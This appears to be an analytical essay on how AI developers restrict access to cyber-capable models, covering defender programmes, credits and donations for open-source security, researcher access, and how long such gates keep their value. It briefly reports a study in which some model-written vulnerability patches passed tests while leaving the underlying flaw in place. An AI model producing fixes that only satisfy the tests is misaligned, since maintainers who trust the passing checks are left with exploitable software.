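Giving access to less friendly examiners can be valuable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the relaxed restrictions that verified defenders get, to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the repairs closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program worked. Some passed the tests while leaving the cause of the flaw in place. A developer promoting its model for security work might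 not have published such a result, though the study covers only six difficult cases and does not include Mythos. The result also suggests that maintainers who are given an AI model will still need skilled people to check its repairs.

### What developers offer those they exclude

Both companies have tried to help people outside their main programmes. At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic promised $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It added a $35 million fund for open-source security in August. It has also supported new tests of how well models write attacks, through a programme that gives outside researchers access to its models. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, it offered $10 million in credits to teams with a record of repairing flaws in open-source software and infrastructure. By April, its free scanning had reached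 more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Credits pay for model use, which most maintainers don't lack. Anthropic found in its first weeks that finding flaws had become easy and that progress now depended on people who could verify and repair them. Yet at launch it promised 25 times as much in credits as in donations. Donations can pay maintainers to review reports, whereas credits are more likely to produce more reports.

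Anthropic's newer scanner gives maintainers more choice. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes free, regular scans for projects that ask for them. Maintainers can take the raw findings if they would rather not wait for human review, and Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October. The extra work is fairer when maintainers have asked for the reports, but there is still just as much of it. A project with one maintainer may need the service most but be least able to use it.

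Researcher access has a similar weakness if the developer decides who qualifies and can withdraw permission after an unwelcome result. OpenAI says its answer is to use clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time, because it doesn't think it is practical or appropriate for a company to choose who may defend themselves. A developer could make that promise more convincing by reserving some places for researchers an independent body selects, and agreeing in advance not to remove them for what they publish.

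### How long a gate keeps its value

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept this class of model from the public for 63 days, until it released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 26 June, 80 days after the announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks, while generating about a third as much text. This is OpenAI's own result on a single test, and Sol did not produce a complete attack on Firefox or on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, without help.

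OpenAI gave Sol safeguards, so its release did not give attackers an unrestricted substitute. Restricted access loses much more of its value when somebody releases a similar model without safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. Counting from April, that would give defenders a head start of about 8 to 14 months.

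Open-source maintainers need longer. They made 532 of the known repairs between 22 May and 2 November, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would take nearly four years to work through the 4,458 reports without a known repair. Even if half of those reports needed no repair, the rest would take almost two years. A company that can repair hundreds of its own flaws in a few weeks benefits far more from the same head start. A developer that wants to protect open-source users should therefore spend time and money on reviewers as well as on finding more flaws.

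Restricting access to a feature can stay useful for longer against accidents than against misuse, because most people who can't get a shopping agent will carry on shopping as before, while a criminal who can't get one model will look for another. If 10% of those shoppers switch to an equally risky rival, the restriction still prevents 90% of the harm it would have prevented with no rival on the market.

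Once attackers can download a comparable model without safeguards, denying verified defenders access to the developer's model does little except slow the defenders down. Defenders could download the unprotected model too, but a hospital's lawyers may forbid it, and its two security staff may not know how to run it safely. The developer should then give access to its defensive tools to anyone whose identity and authorisation it can check, however small their organisation.
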